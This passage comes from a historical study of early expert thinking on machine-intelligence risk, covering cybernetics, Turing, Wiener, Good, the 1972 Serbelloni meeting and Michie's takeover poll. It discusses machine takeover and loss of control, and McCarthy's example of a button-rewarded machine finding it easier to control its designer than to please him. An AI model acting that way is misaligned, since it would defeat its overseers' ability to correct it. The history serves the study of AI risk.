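What the group ignored mattered because its members influenced what others studied. In *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims (1991) came to see such elite groups as setting a field's priorities, because their shared assumptions about what is valid and valuable affect who gets funding and what gets published. But the Macy members shared less than their reputation suggested. In 1952 McCulloch complained that growing secrecy kept von Neumann and Bavelas from presenting relevant work. When he had to summarise the consensus of all ten conferences,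 the most notable agreement he could report was that members had got to know one another better and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

### The Ratio Club

The British cyberneticians had a smaller, more informal group, which Husbands and Holland describe in *The Ratio Club*. It was a dining club of 21 members that met from 1949 to 1955, usually in the basement of a London neurological hospital, and held a reunion in 1958. Its founder, the neurologist John Bates, wanted people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Turing joined, as did Good, who had worked under him as a wartime codebreaker. Other members included Grey Walter, who built the first autonomous mobile robots, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. McCulloch gave the opening talk, so the British and American groups were in touch from the start.

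Bates barred professors, and any member who became one was supposed to resign. The rule encouraged free argument, but the club would lose members just as they gained the standing that impresses officials. It still had useful connections. Two members worked at the government's radar research establishment, Good worked for British intelligence, and the electronics expert Harold Shipton was the son-in-law of Clement Attlee, the prime minister until October 1951.

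Husbands and Holland list 38 meetings and give titles for most of the talks. The members discussed pattern recognition, noise in the nervous system, the control of muscles and, on one evening, telepathy. Turing spoke on "Educating a Digital Computer" in December 1950. The title closest to machine-intelligence risk is "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines", a talk by the physicist Donald MacKay in December 1952. The peril could as easily have been a logical trap for the machine as a danger to people.

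Turing lived in Manchester, too far away to attend regularly, and had told Bates so when he joined. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) contrasts the later Macy conferences, which spread their ideas through published transcripts, with the club, whose influence depended on its members' own careers. A warning given at a club dinner would have reached outsiders only if someone present repeated it.

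### Turing's broadcasts

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a radio talk broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine of that sort, a computer could imitate it. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's.

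The usual objection came from the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine only follows orders, but pointed out that people can give orders without knowing what the results will be.

Near the end of the talk, Turing warned that a machine that can think might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" People might manage to keep such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, but as a species they would still feel greatly humbled. He expected this to happen within a thousand years, if it happened at all. He raised the point while discussing what he called irrational arguments against thinking machines, which he thought people made because they disliked the idea. He still wanted the research to continue, because it would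 help people find out how they themselves think.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

In the May talk, Turing allowed that people might still be able to switch the machines off, so the talk omits loss of control, which is half of the definition of machine-intelligence risk. The Manchester talk includes loss of control but does not explain why the machines' goals would differ from people's. Neither talk offers a remedy beyond switching off the power. Turing had part of a causal belief, and he died in 1954 without developing it.

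Other experts were reassuring the public at the same time. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs from transcripts five talks by British computer pioneers, including Turing's in May. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, warned listeners not to conclude that a computer thinks for itself, and endorsed Lovelace's remark. Three days later the mathematician Max Newman expressed reservations about the remark, and a week after that Turing rejected its usual meaning. An audience of perhaps 90,000, disproportionately academics, could thus hear three specialists give different answers about whether a machine can think for itself, a question that comes before any question of risk. The only review of Turing's talk that Jones found was by Martin Armstrong, who wrote that the idea of thinking machines did not frighten him but struck him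 as a misuse of words.

### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

Wiener made a much fuller argument in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

Wiener began with the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Many people inferred from this that they could always interfere with its operation. His counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to those that best correspond to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could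 beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought such programs had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener next argued that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but a fast machine can finish its task before they do, just as a car can hit a wall before a slow driver reacts. An off switch is not enough, because the operator may not know that something is wrong until it is too late to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with working muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. His argument is a good reply to Turing's suggestion about turning off the power, although Wiener did not mention Turing.

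If people cannot correct a machine in time, the result depends on the purpose they gave it at the start. Wiener concluded that they had better be sure they have given it the purpose "which we really desire", rather than something that only resembles it. His examples were of instructions that somebody or something carries out too literally:

- In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the words to stop it.
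- In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.
- A bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner, who might learn only after the unsold bottles had piled up that production should have stopped six months earlier.
- A machine that controls nuclear weapons cannot learn from real nuclear wars, since enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

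The factory is a weak example of machine-intelligence risk, because its owner can shut it down and lose only money. The weapons machine meets both parts of the definition, since nobody could call back an attack it had launched.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. This separate argument depends on machines far more capable than a checkers program, and Wiener thought that for a long time the brain would remain better than any machine at some level. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads him as suggesting that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. That reading fits the passage about slaves, but the argument about speed and purpose applies equally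 to a machine that never questions anything.

He had less to say about remedies. He thought that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with what the machines can do, and that scientists should try to imagine where new powers may lead before rushing to use them. He did not say who should do this, or how anyone could check a machine's purpose before starting it.

### Samuel's refutation

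Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

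Samuel's reply is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, which does suggest that machines might acquire a will, but it doesn't answer Wiener's main argument. The broom and the bottle factory cause harm by doing exactly what somebody told them to do. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded by allowing for subsidiary intentions. If a program works out its own intermediate aims, its author may fail to foresee them, as Turing had pointed out in 1951 when discussing Lovelace. The real disagreement between Wiener and Samuel was over whether programmers could know in advance where their instructions would lead, and whether they would have time to step in if they were wrong.

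Wiener made the stronger argument on that question, but Samuel knew more about the machines of the day. Wiener had no example of a computer doing serious harm because it ran too fast for people to correct it, and his best evidence was a program that its own programmer said was harmless. A reader of *Science* in 1960 could reasonably have sided with Samuel.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he called Wiener's concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a disaster counted against any claim that the danger was close, but they were a poor test of an argument about machines that nobody had yet built.

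In the same comments, Samuel quotes a 1952 paper that helps Wiener's case. In it, Wiener judged machines to be far simpler than human beings and thought the danger lay in human "stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will in the machines. Wiener's 1960 argument about purpose is consistent with this, so Samuel had refuted a belief that the argument did not require. Wiener had become more worried by 1960, and the checkers program was probably one reason. If so, he was adjusting a causal belief to new evidence, as Haas expects of experts.

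### Wiener's campaigns

Wiener had been campaigning since 1947, mostly about other dangers. That year a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles. Wiener refused and published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that such missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and that he did not expect to publish anything more that militarists could misuse. He hoped other scientists would read the letter and make "their own independent decisions", but he did not ask them to sign or join anything, even though the Federation of American Scientists already existed. The *Atlantic Monthly*'s editor also described his indignation as typical of many scientists who had served in the war.

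Wiener's next campaign was about jobs. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, after a large corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) explained that he could have told the corporation how a cheap, fast computer could take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, drive the machinery, and check the results as it went. This would lead to "the factory without employees". He expected a crisis within ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two years if a war sped things up.

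Wiener had turned the company down, but he knew others would soon have the same idea. He offered Reuther two courses and promised to support either. The unions could help make the machines and keep the profits for labour, or they could try to suppress the technology altogether. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would look for an industrial firm with a decent labour policy, though he admitted he knew of none he could trust that was also strong enough to keep control of the results.

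Wiener had approached the unions before, without success. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which he complained that union officials knew about wages and working conditions but were "totally unprepared" for larger questions about the future of labour. According to the online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his letter to Reuther did not lead to the joint planning he wanted either. Reuther did act on automation, but in the usual ways of a union leader. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines, and later pressed for federal job training and aid to distressed communities.

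Wiener also appealed directly to the public. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he recalled deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". In 1949 he drafted *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), a newspaper article that never ran. It warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" (quoted in a *New York Times* piece by John Markoff, reposted by BeyondTHC). His popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work. It also used the story of the monkey's paw to warn against handing decisions to machines, so part of the 1960 argument was already in print, though it shared the book with chapters on factories.

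TIME's *Come the Revolution* reported that businessmen now listened to Wiener as a prophet, and that he had been guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. His last book on these themes, *God and Golem, Inc.*, appeared in 1964, the year he died. In it he treated the problem of human purposes and machines as part of an inquiry into science and religion.

### Labour and the public, but no colleagues

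Wiener's choice of allies suited automation, the danger he thought most urgent, because the factory workers it threatened already had powerful organisations with a reason to listen. A machine that people could not correct threatened no particular group, and no organisation represented its possible victims.

The same thing happened when other intellectuals took up automation. Thirty-four of them, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the publisher of *Scientific American*, signed a statement called *The Triple Revolution* in 1964. Within a year, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines had carried stories or comment on it, according to *Modern Age*, which described it as mainly an analysis of automation and unemployment. The fear of losing control of machines was also familiar, but most readers regarded it as a subject for fiction. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a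 feature in *Fortune*, called it a notion that had always haunted the human race, and cited the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

Wiener also drew a different lesson from the bomb than the young physicists in Washington. He wrote in *A Scientist Rebels* that scientists who do such work end up "putting unlimited powers in the hands of" the people they least trust. The physicists had lobbied Congress, but Wiener withheld his work, which he could do alone. This also set him apart from colleagues such as von Neumann, who worked closely with the government. In the early 1950s he also broke with McCulloch and Pitts, for personal reasons, and so lost touch with the people best placed to help him organise.

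Timing may have mattered most. Wiener did not set out his full argument until the end of 1959, after the groups that might have debated it had stopped meeting. The last Macy conference took place in 1953, and the Ratio Club's regular meetings ended in 1955. Cybernetics had not established itself in American universities either, and the few programmes that existed usually ended when their founders retired or died. Wiener gave his 1959 lecture to a committee of scientists concerned with human welfare, a suitable audience, but most of them had not spent the previous decade thinking about learning machines. Decades later, a LessWrong contributor remarked in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on how closely the article matched the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

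### Scoring the cyberneticians

These ratings apply only to machine-intelligence risk. Wiener would score higher on a scale for automation and unemployment.

| | Wiener | The wider network | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | In mathematics and control | In computing and brain science | Shared by a network |
| Normative beliefs | Scientists answer for the use of their work | Little interest in ethics as a group | Held by individuals |
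| Causal beliefs | A full account of the danger, little on remedies | Turing agreed in part; Hartree and Samuel reassured the public | Held by individuals |
| Validity standards | None for this subject | Strict for models of the brain, none for this subject | Absent |
| Policy enterprise | Only on weapons and jobs | None | Absent |

The rating for expertise is generous. The cyberneticians had as good a claim as anyone to understand thinking machines, but officials consulted them about radar, gunnery and weapons, and no government had asked who understood the risks of machine intelligence. On values, Wiener went beyond general unease. *Ethical challenges to citizens of ‘The automatic Age’* (2004) credits him with principles of justice and a practical method for applying them to information technology. Others in the network may have shared some of his values, but those values did not become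 a common reason to act.

The lack of validity standards is striking because the Macy group could be rigorous about other things. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message claiming that the brain has too few nerve cells to account for human abilities, which cast doubt on McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron. Pitts ended the debate by showing that the calculation was invalid. Wiener and Samuel had no such way to settle their dispute about what a single checkers program implied, and neither proposed an experiment that could have shown who was right. The rest of Wiener's evidence came from analogies and stories.

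Wiener spent years writing to unions, editors and fellow scientists, and the measures he asked for would have kept missile research from the military or protected workers from unemployment. He asked no government, company or scientific body to act on the danger that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it.

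## Early artificial intelligence, 1956 to 1979: forecasts without a policy programme

In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, proposed a summer workshop together with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. They gave the study of thinking machines a new name, "artificial intelligence" (AI), and conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The workshop took place in 1956, and over the next twenty years researchers in the field that grew out of it made many forecasts of machines as intelligent as people. Some leading researchers thought that such machines might be dangerous. They held a meeting about the danger in 1972, after which most of them dropped the subject.

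### A small, close-knit field

Minsky and McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" so that they could study problem solving without competition from psychologists, according to a *Science* article reprinted in SIGART (1973), the newsletter of an American society of AI researchers. McCarthy later gave another reason, which was that he wanted to avoid cybernetics so that he wouldn't have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. By the time Wiener published his warning in 1960, the people best placed to answer it had already formed a separate field, partly to get away from him.

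Most of the work took place in a few laboratories at MIT, Stanford University, the Stanford Research Institute and Carnegie-Mellon University in the United States, and at Edinburgh in Britain. In 1973 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was providing about $4.5 million a year for American AI research, most of it to the large centres, and the National Science Foundation another $1.5 million. SIGART's editor noticed that he, his co-editor, the society's chairman and the previous chairman had all studied under Allen Newell at Carnegie at the same time. The researchers had a newsletter, an international conference and often a common training, which was much more than the cyberneticians had after 1955.

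They also shared the aim of building intelligence, and for a time many of them believed they would soon succeed. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, puts the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon of Carnegie predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Later writers have made some of the other forecasts sound bolder than they were. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical settings and in face-to-face services. These forecasts described what machines would be able to do. None was a warning, and none addressed whether anyone could correct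 the machines.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had belonged to the Ratio Club, went further. In a 1959 report he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. An acknowledgement quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* shows that he spoke on the subject at a Los Angeles conference in October 1962 and in the AI sessions of an engineers' meeting the following January. Some AI researchers therefore heard him early. The full version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, appeared in 1965. Its central argument has four steps.

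1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
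4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The second step follows from the definition, but the third is less certain than Good thought. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. Even a brilliant designer may also have to wait for factories and experiments.

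The proviso in the last step is the argument's only hint of danger. It is odd because Good hoped to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. A machine that would answer honestly is already under a good deal of control, and without that control nobody could trust its answer.

Good had about half of the causal belief. He saw that people might lose control of the machine, and mentioned elsewhere in the paper that the human race might become redundant. But he gave no reason why the machine's aims would differ from people's, although Wiener had given one in 1960.

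Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and most of it is a theory of how to do so. He was not trying to slow the work down. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In 1962 he estimated that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

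### Michie and the Serbelloni meeting

In 1970, an article in *Life* magazine presented the public with an idea like Good's intelligence explosion. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, and that a few months after it began to educate itself, its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied having said this. Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article, including Alan Turing's first name given as "Ronald", to make the denial credible.

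Among researchers, Donald Michie did the most with the idea. He was a close friend of Good's from their codebreaking years and by then headed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. In 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation to support a conference on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker". Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct what followed. Ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. Nine came from AI research or the computer industry, and the tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor".

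Michie included Good's paper in the conference reading, along with an essay by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum on the social effects of computers and two purely technical papers. Powell points out that Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article, which explained how a machine could do harm by following its instructions.

The group came close to Wiener's position anyway. An outline by Cordell Green of Stanford lists the risks they discussed, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and the possibility that autonomous networks running a city might disregard human values. Together, these two entries describe machine-intelligence risk. Other entries concern misuse, such as aids for "political megalomaniacs", or cut-throat international competition. The group proposed mostly technical remedies, including auditing procedures for programs and research on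 programs that could understand other programs, but they also considered state monitoring of access to large databases.

The members then signed a joint conclusion that called for no action, because machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy, by then at Stanford, had thought about the question more carefully than most. He believed that machines more intelligent than people were probably possible, and that they might take five years or five hundred. He also saw that if people built a self-improving system without understanding its improvements, and rewarded it whenever its designer pressed a button, it might be easier for the machine to control the designer than to please him. But he judged existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous, and expected that whoever learned to build real intelligence would by then know much more about what policy to adopt. He added that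 people could even ask the machine, a suggestion with the same flaw as Good's proviso.

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous, and attributes the claim to both threats to funding and the researchers' faith in their own work. Funding plausibly affected Michie, who knew before the conference that an official review was about to hurt his laboratory. His original plan covered only threats, while the final agenda also covered benefits. Yet Michie was the one who pursued the subject afterwards. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, tried three times to arrange a second conference, and raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others. The Americans had less to fear from the British review than Michie did, so their loss of interest is easier to explain by McCarthy's stated view that nothing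 useful could be done yet.

### What the experts told the pollsters

Michie gave the Serbelloni group a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. The same questions went to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie (1973) reported the results of this wider survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*.

The poll asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie reported the results in a single sentence, without giving counts or saying how many of the 67 had skipped the question. Most respondents expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

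The survey reported the answers about timing in a graph. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. These answers are far more cautious than the famous forecasts of the period. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them had still not been proved wrong more than forty years later.

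Roughly half of the specialists who answered thought the danger more than negligible. This is good evidence that the idea was respectable among experts, but it does not make them a community. They answered separately, and had no way of knowing how the others had replied until Michie published the results in February 1973. Nobody asked them what would cause a takeover or what could prevent it, so two people who both chose "substantial" may have had quite different events in mind. Someone who expected human-level machines in more than fifty years could also choose "substantial" and see no reason to act in the 1970s. The computer scientists gave no account of how policy might change the outcome, whereas Rowland and Molina, when they published their hypothesis about the ozone layer in 1974, named a gas that factories could stop making.

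Michie also wrote in his article that Samuel's checkers program had helped to discredit cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", which Samuel had used against Wiener in the previous decade. Michie was a leader of the field, and although he rejected the doctrine, he still did not take up Wiener's conclusion.

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) used a more elaborate method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's combined answers, and can then revise their own. The researchers gave the experts a list of products that AI research might lead to. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale, and judged whether its applications and effects were possible and desirable. Asking about products was a sensible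 way to study commercial technology but a poor way to learn about a machine that escaped its makers' control, because nobody would plan such a machine as a product.

The same researchers described their difficulties in IEEE Spectrum (1974). The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, and some who disliked the method answered half-heartedly. Participants also had to rate their own expertise, and because novices tended to rate themselves generously while true experts were modest, the novices' answers got too much weight. The 1973 paper includes a table on human-level machines, but according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the table appears to report Michie's data, so it doesn't independently confirm his poll.

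The field briefly took up these questions at its 1973 international conference, which gave three sessions to funding, applications and impact. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) called this a "timely burst of attention". Muehlhauser knows of no other expert poll on when human-level machines would arrive until 2005.

### Jobs and privacy

Governments did seek advice about computers in these years, but on other subjects. The *Triple Revolution* statement, sent to President Johnson in March 1964, argued that computers and automatic machinery together were breaking the link between work and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the economist Robert Solow and Walter Reuther, the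 union leader Wiener had written to in 1949.

In their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commissioners rejected the idea that automation would soon leave most people without work. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand. They recommended public employment for people who could not find other jobs, and a minimum income for families. Whether or not their economics was right, they explained what caused unemployment and proposed measures that followed from that explanation.

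Privacy also became a matter for experts and legislators. In the mid-1960s advisers to the federal Bureau of the Budget proposed a national data centre to combine records from many agencies. A House subcommittee held critical hearings in 1966, and the government never built the centre. In 1972 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed a committee on automated personal data systems, and Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, later became its chair. In 1973 the committee proposed a code of fair information practice, under which no organisation could keep a secret system of personal records and people could see and correct what a system held about them. Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974.

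Ware's committee looks rather like the core of an epistemic community. Its members had recognised expertise, a common account of how record systems harm people, and a remedy that a legislature could enact. They also had some advantages over Michie, because the databases already existed, voters could imagine their own files in them, and a government department had asked for advice. The danger they described came from what owners might do with machines they controlled, and no official was asking about machines that might stop obeying their owners.

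### The Lighthill report

In Britain, officials were asking whether AI research deserved public money. The Science Research Council, which had funded Michie's work since 1963, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, to review the field. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. The council usually assembled a group of experts for such reviews, but its chairman, Brian Flowers, explained that he had not thought it possible to find "a dispassionate body of experts". Haas's definition requires recognition from outside, and the official in charge of the money had publicly declined to let the field's own experts judge it.

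Lighthill spent about two months on his survey. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer-based study of the nervous system, and the building of robots, which he saw as a weak bridge between the other two. He was cautiously optimistic about automation and the nervous system, but thought the prospects for robots were discouraging at best. He also wondered whether the men who built robots were making up for their inability to give birth. Researchers replied that his categories were arbitrary and that robots were a tool for studying intelligence. By June 1973 the council had failed to renew Michie's main grant, and only money from continental Europe was keeping his robot team together. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government later ended support for AI at all but two universities.

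American researchers responded quickly. Eleven of them signed a letter to the council praising the Edinburgh work. McCarthy joined Michie in a televised debate with Lighthill, and SIGART's editor offered to collect members' views for a joint response from the American AI community. The field could evidently act together when someone threatened its funding, but a year earlier, when several of its leading members had listed the dangers of their research, they had agreed to wait.

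The damage to the field's authority was worst in Britain. In the United States, ARPA was also becoming nervous about basic research, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, describes the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes". The change in what researchers were willing to predict lasted longer. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier forecasts had failed. In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote that the field had "always been on the border of respectability". Researchers in such a field had little to gain from warning the public about machines more intelligent than people, because sceptics would have dismissed the warning as another inflated forecast.

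### Weizenbaum against McCarthy

Weizenbaum made the period's best-known attack on AI from inside computer science. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions, and he was troubled by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain things even if they could. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976), a mild response from Stanford, suggested that even readers who were not alarmed by the book could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria".

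McCarthy's review was much harsher. He blamed the book on "new left" politics and challenged Weizenbaum to name a way to knowledge other than science. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, called some of McCarthy's tactics "simply indecent" and answered the review point by point.

Part of the quarrel was about values. McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient treated by a machine will learn to see himself as an object. He also thought that the Defense Department, the field's chief sponsor, was bad on the whole, and that governments would use speech recognition to listen to telephone calls.

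Weizenbaum and McCarthy's dispute reflected a deeper disagreement about what counts as knowledge. Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know that his children were his own. He doubted that anyone could have an authentic model of human beings that did not rest on moral and philosophical thinking. McCarthy wanted claims that science could check. "No wonder we talk past one another," Weizenbaum concluded. No experiment could have settled the matter, since they disagreed about whether an experiment was the right sort of evidence.

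Neither man was arguing mainly about machine-intelligence risk. Weizenbaum saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, and he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it would not learn about the world as people do. He could have based a warning like Wiener's on that premise, but he argued instead that people should keep certain tasks for themselves. That argument does not depend on whether computers stay under human control.

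The quarrel also divided people with similar concerns. Powell notes that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group both worried about programs that nobody could understand. Michie had already spent several years trying to interest his colleagues in the social effects of their research, yet he condemned Weizenbaum's "demagogy" and sided with science and technology. Once people were arguing for or against the field, a researcher who raised a danger probably risked being taken for an opponent.

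### Scoring the AI researchers

The table sets the field beside the cyberneticians.

| | Cybernetics, 1946–1964 | Early AI, 1956–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Shared by a network | Shared by a network, but in doubt in Britain from 1973 |
| Normative beliefs | Held by individuals | Held by individuals |
| Causal beliefs | Held by individuals | Held by individuals, and briefly close to shared |
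| Validity standards | Absent | Absent |
| Policy enterprise | Absent | Held by individuals |

The rating for causal beliefs is the most debatable. The Serbelloni group met for five days, listed both parts of the danger and signed a joint conclusion, which is the kind of contact that "shared by a network" requires. But the list was a record of what the members had discussed. They did not agree on how likely any of it was or what would cause it, and they did not build on one another's work afterwards.

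Michie and McCarthy differed in their values. Michie thought the risks called for study and public education, while McCarthy thought the greater mistake would be to give up a technology that could solve urgent problems. The field also had no validity standard for deciding whose opinion was right. The poll and the Delphi study measured opinion, and Michie wrote in *Nature* that an objective basis for predicting the social impact of machine intelligence was "lacking at present".

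The field did better than the cyberneticians on only one criterion, and it did so because of Michie's efforts. He recommended audits of computer programs, proposed a university course covering the social aspects of AI, and invited the Labour politician Shirley Williams to the second conference he was planning, on the Greek island of Spetsai. He could not find enough money or participants to hold it in 1974, 1975 or 1976. Biologists, by contrast, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on limits to their own experiments.

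## 1980 to 2000: computer scientists organise against other dangers

In the 1970s, Michie could not gather enough people for a second small conference. By the end of the 1980s, American computer scientists had an organisation with more than 3,000 members and some success in changing government plans, but they had founded it to prevent nuclear war. In the same years, a handful of writers kept writing about machines that people could not control, mostly for readers outside the computing profession.

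### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started a mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020) trace how it developed in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, a computer system for American air defence. People from Stanford joined, and in the summer of 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It modelled its local chapters on those of Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members had shown how to take a moral position on nuclear war while speaking as professionals.

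Members disagreed about what they were entitled to say, as Compton and Szilard had in 1945. Lucy Suchman led discussions about whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to keep to technical arguments about the limits of computers, and the group's early publications mostly did.

CPSR had two specific government programmes to oppose. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), research towards a nationwide missile defence that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States from deploying. The same year the Defense Department's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative to apply AI to a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The initiative spent about a billion dollars over ten years.

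Ornstein, Smith and Suchman attacked the second programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and that nobody should rely on them for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. This was the closest CPSR came to addressing machine-intelligence risk. They warned that software breaks down in ways its makers have not foreseen, but did not suggest that a machine might work well towards an end nobody wanted.

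### Why nobody could trust the software

David Parnas, the best-known critic of SDI's software, came from inside the defence establishment. He had helped develop the battle computer program for a Navy fighter-bomber, still advised the Navy, and told The New York Times (1985) that he had no objection to weapons development in general. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join an advisory panel on computing that paid $1,000 a day, as he recalled in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas argued as follows.

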